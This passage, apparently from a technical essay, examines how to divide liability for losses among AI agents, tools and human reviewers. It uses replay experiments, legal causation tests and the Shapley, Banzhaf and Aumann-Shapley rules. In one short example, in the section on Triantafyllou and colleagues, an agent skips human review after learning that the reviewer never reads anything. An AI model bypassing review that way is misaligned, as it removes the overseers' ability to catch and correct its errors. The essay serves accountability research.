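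The cause was hidden state. The saved data did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position as well, all 24 states matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have exposed the error, because they all started from the same wrong position. Comparing final scores would not have either, because they were the same throughout.

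How much such a mismatch matters depends on what the investigator wants to compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs in an old collection from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, by rerunning the recorded code without a language model. They counted a replay as faithful if it matched the original's printed output, database changes and test results.

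| What had to match | Declared settings | Random generator also reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches under the declared settings came from the expiry times of login tokens, which appeared in the printed output but did not change the databases. Even for a harm table in dollars, an investigator who replays the agent itself has reason to use the standard in the first row rather than the second, because a live agent reads the printed output and might act differently if it changes.

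Even the strictest standard missed some differences. In one case, Liu and Lu logged out of an account in two replays that had matched the original on every check. An earlier login token still worked in the first replay but not in the second. The first replay had used a different token for each login, while the second had reused one token, and the log printed only the first token. If a pipeline's payment system used tokens this way, a corrected payment might go through in one replay and fail in another for reasons unrelated to anyone's fault.

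Snapshots cannot capture the randomness that language models add. *Causal Agent Replay* explains that a model on a provider's servers can give different answers even at its most predictable setting, because the results of its arithmetic depend partly on which other requests it is processing at the same time. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can reproduce its answers exactly. Most companies rent their models, so they will have to accept a weaker standard, which requires the restored pipeline to produce the same spread of outcomes as the original but not the same outcome each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept this standard if the investigator sets the permitted difference in advance and replays the pipeline enough times to measure the difference.

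### How many replays are enough

Suppose each replay of the payment pipeline loses either 0 or 120. The standard deviation is largest, at 60, when the two results are equally likely. The average of 100 replays then has a standard error of 60/√100 = 6. Running 100 replays for each of the table's eight cells takes 800 replays in total.

The errors carry over into the charges. A last-in charge is the difference between two cells, so its standard error can be as high as √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5. A Shapley share for three parties combines all eight cells, four with a weight of 1/3 and four with a weight of 1/6:

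6 × √(4 × (1/3)² + 4 × (1/6)²) ≈ 4.5

The Shapley share is less noisy because it averages over more replays. An interaction term for all three parties is much noisier because it adds and subtracts all eight cells at full weight. Its standard error can be as high as 6 × √8, or about 17. In the payment case, the interaction term is 54.

These are upper limits, and the error is much smaller for a cell where nearly every replay ends the same way. T's equal-split share was 27 and H's was 36. The standard error of the difference can be as high as 6, and at that level a gap of 9 measured from 800 replays would not reliably show that H's share was larger. Halving the error would take 3,200 replays, four times as many. Rare losses are also easy to miss. If a fault causes the full loss 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that it never does so in 100 replays, and the table will then show 0 where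 the true average is 3.6.

Each extra party doubles the number of cells and therefore the cost. Ten parties need 1,024 cells, or 102,400 replays at 100 per cell. If a replay cost 50 cents, the table would cost $400 for three parties and $51,200 for ten, which is a lot to spend on dividing a $120,000 loss.

An investigator who needs only last-in charges can skip most of the combinations. For ten parties, those charges require 11 cells, one with every party at fault and one for each party corrected alone. Shapley shares depend on every cell, but an investigator can estimate them by sampling the orders in which the faults could be added. The investigator picks an order at random, starts with every party following its reference behaviour, and introduces the faults one at a time, replaying the pipeline after each. A party's contribution in that order is the change in the loss when its fault is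 introduced. In the payment case, the order T, A, H gives contributions of 0 for T, 30 for A and 90 for H, while the order H, T, A gives 0 for H, 0 for T and 120 for A. A party's estimated share is its average contribution over many random orders.

For ten parties, each order takes 11 replays, so 1,000 orders take 11,000. Each contribution is between −120 and 120, so the standard error of a share is at most 120/√1,000, or about 3.8. Filling all 1,024 cells with 100 replays each would reduce this limit to about 1.3, but would take about nine times as many replays. The advantage of sampling grows with the number of parties, because the limit on the error depends only on how many orders the investigator samples. With 20 parties, 1,000 orders would take 21,000 replays, while the full table would have more than a million cells.

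*Causal Agent Replay* adds two refinements. It uses each random order twice, the second time in reverse, so that a fault that came early the first time comes late the second time. It also runs new replays whenever the same combination of faults comes up again. Reusing the first result would save money but make the shares look more certain than they are.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how closely Shapley values estimated by sampling match the exact values. They studied simulated economies, stock markets and social networks to find out which agents' actions had led to events such as a market crash. To build each alternative history, they replaced some actions with safe ones chosen by experts, forced the agents to repeat the rest, and let the simulation respond. For the test, they used the economy and the stock market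 with four agents acting over five steps. These 20 actions have 1,048,576 possible combinations, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

Cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, was used to compare the sampled and exact scores. With ten samples, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model. With 1,000 samples, it typically exceeded 0.99, but this required roughly 20,000 simulated histories.

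This is good evidence that sampling finds the main contributors, but cosine similarity can be high even when individual shares are too inaccurate for dividing money. If the exact shares are 27, 57 and 36 and the estimates are 20, 60 and 40, the similarity is still above 0.99, but T would pay about a quarter less than it should. Firms that intend to pay according to the shares should ask for the error in each share in dollars.

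Engineers who only want to fix the pipeline can run far fewer replays. In Sharma's simulation, calculating Shapley values took an average of 280.1 replays per episode, while finding the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss took 2.3.

### Missing logs and interested parties

All of this requires a record to restore from. Chen and colleagues re-examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. They concluded that in at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably say which step had caused the failure. In the payment case, a log of only A's output would show a payment to the old account, but not whether T had supplied that account or A had ignored a newer one.

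Chen and colleagues then collected 220 failures with complete records and tested how much it helped to include the inputs and the description of the system. Their best method for reading logs found the right step 17% of the time without this information and 30% of the time with it. Letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the episode raised this to 33%. In these tests, keeping complete logs helped more than being able to replay.

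The firms that keep the logs will often have to pay for the harm. T's supplier knows when it last updated the bank details, A's developer knows what instructions A received, and the company that employs H knows how long the batch stayed open on the screen. Each firm may pay less if its own record is incomplete. If the log of what T returned is missing, an investigator can vary only what A and H did, and will tend to attribute T's fault to them, just as the agent-only method in Sharma's simulation attributed lost messages to the agent.

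Firms can make tampering harder by sending one another a hash of their logs at the end of each day. If a firm later edits its log, the log will no longer match the hash. This doesn't help with entries that were false from the start or never recorded, so the firms should also agree on what each log must contain, including both inputs and outputs.

The party that runs the replays can also influence the result. It could try several random seeds and report the most favourable, or stop replaying when its own share happens to look low. The contract should therefore fix the number of replays and the method for choosing seeds, and give the other parties enough access to repeat the calculation.

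## Charging each party its marginal contribution

Given a complete harm table, the simplest rules charge each party its marginal contribution, which is the increase in harm when its fault is added to a particular set of other faults. The rules differ in which set they use. A last-in charge is the increase when all the other faults are already present, and a first-in charge is the increase when none are. A fixed-order rule adds the faults one at a time in an agreed order and charges each party the increase from its own fault.

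| Rule | T | A | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-in | 72 | 120 | 90 | 282 |
| First-in | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Pipeline order (T, A, H) | 0 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Reverse order (H, A, T) | 72 | 48 | 0 | 120 |

T's outdated records raise the loss from 48 to 120 when A and H are already at fault, so T's last-in charge is 72. When A and H are careful, the same records cause no loss, so T's first-in charge is zero. When the faults are added in pipeline order, T's adds nothing, A's raises the loss to 30, and H's raises it to 120.

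The interaction terms explain the totals. They were 12 for A alone, 18 for T and A, 36 for A and H, and 54 for all three. Last-in charges count each term once for every party in it, because any one of those parties could have prevented that part of the loss:

12 × 1 + 18 × 2 + 36 × 2 + 54 × 3 = 282

A company that collected all three charges would receive $282,000 for a loss of $120,000. First-in charges cover only the 12, so the company bears the loss from the other 108, which required more than one fault.

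Fixed-order charges always add up to the harm, because each interaction term goes entirely to whichever of its parties comes last. In pipeline order, A is charged the 18 it shares with T, and H is charged the 36 and the 54. In reverse order, A is charged the 36, and T is charged the 18 and the 54. T's supplier would prefer the pipeline order and H's employer the reverse. One could argue for the pipeline order because H had the last chance to stop the payments, but then the reviewer is always charged for every interaction it is part of, however bad T's records are. Components that work in parallel have no natural order.

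Scaling down the last-in charges in proportion also makes them add up, giving T 30.6, A 51.1 and H 38.3. But if the company treats the four payments as separate claims and scales the charges for each, the totals become T 27, A 57 and H 36. The parties would then have a reason to argue about how many claims there were.

### The but-for test

Lawyers call the last-in comparison the but-for test, which checks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault. In Ferey and Dehez's terms, a fault passes the test if removing it from the full set of faults reduces the harm to zero. When a fault caused only part of a loss, Lando and Schweizer use the test to cap the defendant's liability at the amount its own due care would have saved. A's fault is a but-for cause of all four bad payments, while T's and H's are each a but-for cause of two.

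The test works well for finding causes when a harm needs several faults. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (Hamblen and Leggatt, 2021) describes a case in which an employee left untested equipment running overnight and a factory burned down. The fire would not have happened if the equipment had been sound, or if the employee had switched it off. Both causes pass the test, but it provides no way to divide the loss between them.

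Hamblen and Leggatt think the test's main weakness is that it admits far too many causes. If a ship sinks in a storm, its cargo would have been safe without the storm, but also without the decision to build the ship. A harm table mostly avoids this problem because it includes only the listed parties and their departures from reference behaviour.

### When no single fault was necessary

The opposite error, charging too little, is harder to fix. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Removing one camper's fire would not have saved the house, so each camper's last-in charge is zero. The last-in charges for the two agents that leaked the same customer file are zero for the same reason.

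Insurers relied on this feature of the test after the UK government closed businesses in March 2020. Some policies covered losses that followed a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without the cases near any particular business. Hamblen and Leggatt accepted that this was probably true, but agreed with the trial court that all the cases in the country were equal causes of the restrictions. About 20 circles of that radius cover England, and on the insurers' reasoning the cases in each circle would probably have made no difference, even though together they led to the restrictions.

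In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) examine several attempts to save the but-for test. One is to describe the harm more precisely, as "destruction by two fires" rather than "destruction". Each fire is then necessary, but only because the description already assumes that both were causes. The same method could make a victim's hat a cause of an injury to "a person wearing a hat".

Another test, popular in German criminal law, removes the competing faults together. If removing all of them prevents the harm but removing any one alone does not, each counts as a cause. This test counts both leaking agents as causes, but it would also count a third agent that was only sending out a newsletter, because removing all three prevents the leak and removing any one alone does not.

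Many courts instead accept a fault as a cause if it was either necessary or sufficient by itself. In the harm table, a fault is sufficient by itself if its first-in charge equals the whole harm. Both campers and both leaking agents meet this test. Wright and Puppe add that a defendant who caused an injury may still owe nothing if it would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody was responsible. If lightning had started one of the fires, the remaining camper could use this argument, even though that camper's fire helped burn down the house.

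### Three people and a car

Adding a sufficiency test is still not enough when it takes more than one of the faults, but not all of them, to cause the harm. The Restatement (Third) gives the example of Able, Baker and Charlie, who each carelessly lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain, and the car rolls over the edge. Any two of them could have moved it, but one alone could not. Suppose the car was worth 30.

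| People leaning | Harm |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0 |
| Any two | 30 |
| All three | 30 |

No one person's fault was necessary, because the other two would have moved the car anyway, so each last-in charge is zero. Each first-in charge is also zero, because no one person's fault was sufficient. Charging in a fixed order puts the whole 30 on whoever comes second. The interaction terms are 30 for each pair and −60 for all three together. Each person belongs to two pairs and to the group of three, so each last-in charge is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0.

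The NESS test solves this by counting a fault as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Able and Baker together were enough to move the car, but Baker alone was not, so Able's fault was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea, and *Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) developed it into the test that lawyers now discuss.

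In a harm table for a single indivisible loss, a party passes the NESS test if there is some set of other faults to which its fault adds the entire loss. The but-for test checks only the set containing everyone else's faults. The two tests give the same result in the original payment case, because only one set of faults could send each payment astray. They differ once the company installs a second lookup tool. If both tools are out of date, T's last-in charge is zero, so T fails the but-for test. But T passes the NESS test, because T, A and H together are enough to lose the large order, and A and H alone are not.

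### What counts as sufficient

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that a sufficient set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison would have taken effect, and by then she was dead. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency in the ordinary sense, because Pamela dies whether or not it holds.

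Wright and Puppe define causal sufficiency more strictly. A set is causally sufficient only if every condition in the process leading to the harm actually occurred. The process of dying from poison never finished, so Claire's act fails the test. The test seems to give the right answer, but applying it requires knowing how the harm came about as well as which combinations of faults would have produced it.

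A harm table doesn't contain that information. Suppose one agent wrongly deletes a customer database, and another agent tries to delete it five minutes later but finds it already gone. Either agent alone would have destroyed the data, so the table is identical to the one for the leaked file. Any rule that uses only the table must therefore treat the late agent the same as an agent whose post helped expose the file. An investigator who thinks the difference matters has to check the log.

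People disagree about whether responsibility should depend on whose action actually caused the harm. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider two people who throw rocks at a bottle. If their model records which rock hit the bottle, the person whose rock arrived too late has no responsibility. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, see reason to prefer a measure that gives each thrower half the responsibility, because both did the same thing with the same information. The first answer fits a dispute about what physically caused the damage, but the second is more appealing for judging conduct, since the late thrower was just lucky.

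### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with a bridge that collapses under a load of 16. A train weighs 10, and three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. With the train on it, the bridge would have collapsed under the weight of 6 alone or under the two weights of 3 together. All three people pass the NESS test, although the person who left the heaviest weight seems to have contributed more.

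Chockler and Halpern offer a number instead. They call a party critical if changing its action alone would have changed the outcome. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party critical, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

A party that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, each of the six supporters is critical, meaning that switching that one vote would change the result, so each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

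For the car, k is 1: if Charlie had stayed away, Able's push would have been critical. Each person's degree is therefore 1/2.

| Case | Necessary faults | Faults sufficient alone | NESS causes | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | Both | None | Both | 1 each |
| Leaked file | None | Both | Both | 1/2 each |
| Car | None | None | All three | 1/2 each |
| Bridge | None | The weight of 6 | All three | 1/2 each |

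These degrees are not shares, because they don't always add up to 1. They total 2 for the forged invoice, 1 for the leaked file and 1.5 for the car. In the payment case, every party that could have stopped a payment has degree 1 for it, so multiplying the degrees by the losses reproduces the last-in charges, which total 282.

The degree of responsibility also has a limitation that Baier and colleagues point out: it depends on the smallest number of changes needed to make a part critical and ignores how many different sets of changes would work. On the bridge, removing either of the smaller weights would make the weight of 6 critical, whereas a weight of 3 becomes critical only if someone removes the 6. Each weight still has a degree of 1/2, because one removal is enough.

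Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests alternatives, such as 1/2^k or giving some changes more weight than others. Experiments he cites suggest that people judge responsibility in roughly this way, but according to later work they also consider how many ways there are for someone to become critical.

The degree is more useful for measuring how well a system tolerates faults, a use Chockler and Halpern propose. If T, A and H all do their jobs and the large order goes to the right account, two of them would have to fail before the third became critical. Each therefore has degree 1/3 for the good outcome, and the payment would still go to the right account if any two failed. For the renumbered bill, A has degree 1 because nothing else would catch it. A company could use these numbers to decide where to add a second check before it loses any money.

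### What one repair would have saved

Last-in charges are also more useful for deciding what to repair than for billing the parties. Each charge is the amount saved by making one repair alone, so the company can compare it with the cost of that repair.

The savings can't be added together. Correcting both T and H would have saved 108, not 72 + 90 = 162, because either correction alone would have saved the large order of 54. Correcting T or H after correcting A would have saved nothing more on these four payments.

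A zero charge also needs care, because a party charged nothing may still have contributed to the harm. Lando and Schweizer show that charging only for necessary faults can leave every party careless. If every charge is zero, an engineer should therefore correct several parties at once and compute the last-in charge for the group. Correcting both leaking agents would have saved the full 100.

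## Averaging marginal contributions with the Shapley value

Charging the faults in a fixed order always accounts for the whole loss, but T's charge is 0 in pipeline order and 72 in reverse order. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages each party's charge over all possible orders, so there is no need to choose one.

### Two ways to compute it

Three faults can occur in six orders.

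| Order of faults | T | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A, H | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| T, H, A | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| A, T, H | 18 | 12 | 90 |
| A, H, T | 72 | 12 | 36 |
| H, T, A | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| H, A, T | 72 | 48 | 0 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** | **36** |

A party's contribution depends on which faults come before its own, but not on how those earlier faults are arranged. The usual formula therefore groups the orders by the set S of parties that come first. With v for an entry in the harm table, n for the number of parties and |S| for the number in S, party i's share is

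the sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parties in S come before i. T comes first in a third of the orders, directly after A alone in a sixth, directly after H alone in a sixth, and last in a third. Its share is

1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 18 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 72 = 27

Splitting each interaction term equally among its parties gives the same answer as averaging over the orders, with less work. The two methods agree because a term is assigned to whichever of its parties comes last among them, and across all the orders each party does so equally often.

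| Interaction term | T | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: 12 | – | 12 | – |
| T and A: 18 | 9 | 9 | – |
| A and H: 36 | – | 18 | 18 |
| T, A and H: 54 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **Share** | **27** | **57** | **36** |

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) uses the same shortcut for losses that spread through a network, splitting the weight of each path equally among the agents who passed the loss along it.

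The average also works when a harm had more causes than it needed. Of the two agents that leaked the customer file, whichever comes first in the ordering pays 100 and the other pays nothing, so each pays 50 on average. The three people who leaned on the car pay 10 each. On the bridge, the person who left the weight of 6 gets 2/3 of the responsibility and the other two get 1/6 each, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure gave all three the same degree of responsibility.

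### The axioms as principles for blame

Shapley proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Full allocation: the shares add up to the harm.
- Symmetry: two parties pay the same if their faults add the same amount to every set of other faults.
- Null party: a party whose fault never changes the harm pays nothing.
- Additivity: if one harm table is the sum of two others, each party's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

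The payment case shows why no other rule meets the conditions. Additivity allows the four payments to be divided separately. The small order to the parts supplier required faults by both T and A. H is a null party for that order, so H pays nothing. T and A must pay equal shares of the 18, so each pays 9. The same reasoning determines how to divide the other three payments.

These principles are not necessarily good ones for assigning blame. Full allocation suits compensation, and Ferey and Dehez note that the law requires it, since the victim should recover the whole loss and, apart from punitive damages, no more. The null-party condition fits causation better than culpability, because it assigns no share to a party whose carelessness did no harm.

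Symmetry is harder to defend. T, A and H pay 18 each for the large order because any of them could have stopped it. They would still pay 18 each if T's supplier could not have known that its records were out of date, while H had noticed something odd and approved the batch anyway to get home early. The harm table would be the same, because it doesn't record intent or negligence. Ferey and Dehez quote the game theorist Peyton Young's warning that symmetry "calls for a judgment about what should be treated equally". Symmetry also applies to the parties as listed, so listing A's model developer and deployer separately raised their combined share from 57 to 75.

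Additivity has no obvious moral meaning, since someone who makes the same mistake twice might deserve more than twice the blame. But it has a practical advantage over scaled-down last-in charges, because the shares are the same whether the company brings one claim or four.

Even this advantage disappears when the harm is an outcome described in words rather than a sum of money. If both vehicles brake at Mu and Najib's snowy junction, neither is responsible for a crash, because braking was the best it could do. One vehicle's responsibility for passing safely is 0.64 and the other's is 0.24. But neither has any responsibility for "crashing or passing safely", because one or the other was bound to happen.

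Mu and Najib also state that widening an avoidable outcome never lowers anyone's responsibility for it. The payment case is a counterexample. T has a third of the responsibility for losing the large order, but none for losing any money at all, because A's fault was necessary and sufficient for that. Their proof assumes that a party's share must rise if every entry in the table rises or stays the same, but shares depend on the differences between entries.

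In 1985 Young gave a more persuasive justification for the Shapley value. He kept full allocation and symmetry, and replaced the other two conditions with the requirement that a party's share depend only on its own marginal contributions and never fall when they rise. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all three conditions. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves the same result for teams of agents that act over many steps.

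A rule that Ferey and Dehez reject violates Young's condition. It starts from the last-in charges of 72, 120 and 90, then subtracts the same amount from each so that they add up to the loss, which gives T 18, A 66 and H 36. If the haulage firm had not put the same invoice in the batch twice, the loss would fall by 36, to 84. T had nothing to do with the duplicate payment, yet its charge would rise from 18 to 30. Under the Shapley value, T pays 27 in both cases.

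### Acceptable judgments

One can also set limits on what anyone should pay, instead of starting from axioms. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey call a division an acceptable judgment if every group of parties pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm its presence added to the total. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the core. The shares of 27, 57 and 36 meet both limits for every group.

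| Group | Harm it would have caused alone | Pays | Harm its presence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 27 | 72 |
| A | 12 | 57 | 120 |
| H | 0 | 36 | 90 |
| T and A | 30 | 84 | 120 |
| T and H | 0 | 63 | 108 |
| A and H | 48 | 93 | 120 |

Anyone checking a division needs only one of the two limits, as long as the shares add up to the total harm. For example, if A's share must be at least the 12 it would have caused alone, the combined share of T and H can be at most 108.

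Many other divisions pass too, including both fixed-order charges at the start of this section. In the payment case, a division passes if it splits each interaction term among the parties involved in that term, in any proportions, so T's share could be anything from 0 to 72. The test can rule out some unreasonable divisions, but it can't choose among the rest.

It also works poorly when one fault can substitute for another. The Shapley value always passes if the harm table is convex, as the payment table is, but can fail otherwise. Each of the two leaking agents would have caused a loss of 100 alone, so each would have to pay at least 100, which is impossible because the total loss to divide is only 100.

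The second lookup tool causes a subtler problem. If both tools are out of date, neither adds to the harm once the other is present. An acceptable judgment can charge a single party no more than its last-in charge, so it must charge both tools nothing. This limit has the same weakness as the but-for test. The Shapley value charges each tool 7.5, A 64.5 and H 40.5. This seems fairer, because the company would have kept 72 of the 120 if both tools had been up to date.

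### Weights for degrees of fault

The weighted Shapley value can include the culpability that symmetry leaves out. Each party has a weight, and the parties to each interaction term divide that term in proportion to their weights. Suppose a court considers H's fault twice as serious as T's or A's, because the company had warned H about approving unread batches. The weights are then 1 for T, 1 for A and 2 for H.

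| Interaction term | T | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: 12 | – | 12 | – |
| T and A: 18 | 9 | 9 | – |
| A and H: 36 | – | 12 | 24 |
| T, A and H: 54 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| **Share** | **22.5** | **46.5** | **51** |

H now pays the most, but it can never pay more than 90, however heavily the court weights its fault, because it did not contribute to the other 30.

Ferey and Dehez find the same reasoning in an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. An employee fell on the bank's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital later gave her negligent advice to have her leg amputated. The Court of Appeal held the bank alone liable for the £53,945 of harm from the fall. It assigned 25% of the further £112,008 of harm from the amputation to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust, so the bank owed £81,947 in total and the trust owed £84,006.

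The method includes no rule for choosing the weights. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) cites a proof that, in a convex table, the core consists of exactly the divisions that some choice of weights produces. A judge could therefore reach any acceptable judgment and then find weights to fit it. Dehez and Ferey describe this more favourably, saying that judgments reveal weights. A judge who charged T nothing, A 30 and H 90 would at least have to defend treating the faults of T and A as negligible next to H's.

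### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, which began as a measure of voting power, averages a party's marginal contributions over all sets of other faults, weighted equally, instead of over orders. T adds 0 when nobody else is at fault, 18 when A is, 0 when H is and 72 when both are, for an average of 22.5. The same calculation gives A 52.5 and H 31.5. The three shares add up to 106.5, which leaves 13.5 of the loss unassigned.

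The missing 13.5 comes from the large order. T's fault makes a difference to that order only when A and H are both at fault, which is one of the four possible sets of other parties at fault, so T pays a quarter of the 54. A and H each pay a quarter for the same reason, and nobody pays the remaining quarter. An interaction term that involves two parties is allocated in full, because each party's fault matters in half of the sets and each pays half. For a term that involves k parties, the index allocates a fraction k/2^(k−1), which is half of the term when k is four.

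The index can also assign shares that add up to more than the harm. Each person who leaned on the car would pay 15, for a total of 45 on a car worth 30. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where four agents all made the wrong choice and any two of them could have corrected it. The Banzhaf shares added up to more than the loss in performance, the last-in shares were all zero, and the Shapley shares added up to exactly the loss.

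The usual remedy is to divide each score by the total, as *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) describes for voting. In the payment case this gives T about 25.4, A 59.2 and H 35.5. But if the company rescales the scores for each payment separately, the shares become 27, 57 and 36, and the parties can again argue over how many claims there were.

The original index is more useful for planning repairs. It gives the average saving from correcting one party when each of the others is equally likely to be careful or at fault, and those savings don't need to add up to a fixed total.

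### Blame in multi-agent systems

Researchers already use the Shapley value to assign credit when they train teams of agents and to estimate how much training data is worth, as *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. Mu and Najib use it to assign responsibility where outcomes depend partly on chance. At the snowy junction, the first vehicle's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the other vehicle brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The first vehicle's share of responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. Mu and Najib then subtract a multiple of each agent's share from its reward, so that responsibility becomes part of the agents' goals, and work out which strategies are stable.

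Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to three types of road crash from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which they recreated in a driving simulator. They divide the road into a few cells and, for each moment before the crash, calculate how likely a crash would have been if some vehicles had switched to the safest available action while the rest did what they actually did. They assume that all the vehicles drive as safely as possible after that moment. They add up these probabilities over all the moments, compute Shapley values and rescale those values to add up to 1.

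| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle, with an SUV in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 |
| An SUV leaving a gas station hits a truck on the highway | SUV 1, truck 0 |

The motorcyclist gets half the responsibility because the measure compares each vehicle's action with the safest one available to it, and the motorcyclist could have stopped. If the comparison were instead with obeying the traffic rules, and the motorcyclist had obeyed them, the driver making the U-turn would get all the responsibility. The truck's zero also depends on the model, which gives it no option except to keep going. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and social norms and doesn't yet cover pile-ups.

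Triantafyllou and colleagues raise a more general problem, that the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for doing better. Suppose an agent submits bad payments worth 100 to a reviewer who approves everything. Either of them could have stopped all the payments, so each is blamed for 50. The agent then learns that the reviewer never reads anything, so it skips the review and runs a quick check of its own. The loss falls to 90, but the agent is blamed for all of it because the reviewer is no longer involved.

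Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation where one agent steered across a grid and a second could overrule it for a penalty. The second agent performed best when it correctly estimated how often the first would steer well, but some incorrect estimates gave it a smaller Shapley share. They prove that no rule can satisfy full allocation, symmetry and the null-party condition while also guaranteeing that better performance never brings more blame.

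Last-in charges do offer that guarantee, but they don't add up to the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise with a weaker guarantee. For every group of parties, their rule takes the loss that correcting the whole group would have avoided, splits it equally among the members who can affect the loss, and averages the shares over all groups. In the payment case, T would pay about 32.3, A 40 and H 34.9, and the company would bear the remaining 12.9.

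### Does the busiest party get the most blame?

A gets a larger share of the blame than T or H, but it also had the most to do. T only had to look up bank details and H only had to read a screen, while A had to check every invoice and every account, so it was involved in all four bad payments. If a company gives most of the work to its best agent, that agent may also get most of the blame when something goes wrong.

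Ability can have the same effect. If the second vehicle at the snowy junction had brakes that never failed, Mu and Najib's method would raise its share from 0.24 to 0.6 and lower the first vehicle's from 0.64 to 0.4, even though both would have driven the same way.

A party's charge depends on how it departed from its reference behaviour, not on how much work it did. An agent that makes every required check pays nothing, even if it handles all of the company's payments. A's share was only 30 when its reference behaviour was to check the ledger without confirming accounts. If the contract had required no checks from A, A would pay nothing, T would pay 45 and H would pay 63. The company would bear the remaining 12, because T and H could not have prevented it.

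Studies of price-fixing support the idea that Shapley shares don't simply follow size. In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2022) compared Shapley shares with the shares lawyers have suggested, which are either equal or based on sales or profits, and found that they mostly differ. A firm's Shapley share depends on how much it could influence prices, as their earlier paper *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* explains.

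This answers the objection only if the reference behaviour is reasonable. A supplier that agrees to make more checks also accepts more liability for missing them, so it may refuse a check that it could make cheaply, or raise its price. Charges also depend on how much work an agent does. An agent that handles ten times as many payments as another, with the same error rate, will cause about ten times the loss. It makes sense to charge it ten times as much compensation, but a company deciding which agent to replace should compare the charges per payment.

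## Harm that grows by degrees and the Aumann-Shapley rule

An agent that handles ten times as many payments will cause ten times the loss only if each bad payment causes its loss independently of the others. Harm often grows faster or slower than the activity that causes it. Extra traffic may do no harm until a service is near capacity, and a bookkeeping error can cost more the longer it stays in the records.

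A harm table can't show how harm grows by degrees, because it treats each party as either at fault or careful. That was reasonable when A skipped its check on one afternoon, but it works badly for amounts, such as the number of actions that went out unreviewed, the breadth of an agent's permissions, the volume of traffic a component sent or its error rate. A party can often reduce one of these amounts without getting it down to zero.

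### Hours without review

Suppose an agent that keeps a company's books makes 3 errors an hour, and each error costs $2 for every hour it stays uncorrected. A reviewer who should be watching leaves for 10 hours, then comes back and corrects everything. If x is the number of hours and y the number of errors per hour, the agent makes xy errors, which last x/2 hours on average, so

harm = xy × x/2 × 2 = x²y = 10² × 3 = $300

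There is no harm if either amount is zero, so the whole $300 is an interaction term. Each party's Shapley charge is $150, and its last-in charge is $300. The charges would be the same if the harm were 10xy, which also comes to $300, because both rules use only the harm with each amount at zero or at its full value.

The Aumann-Shapley rule, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, also uses the levels in between. Imagine all the amounts rising together from zero to their actual levels, always in the same proportion. At each point, a party's marginal harm is the extra harm from one more unit of its amount. The party's share is its amount multiplied by its marginal harm, averaged over the whole rise. With f for the harm, xᵢ for party i's amount and t for the fraction of the way up,

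share of i = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (tx) dt

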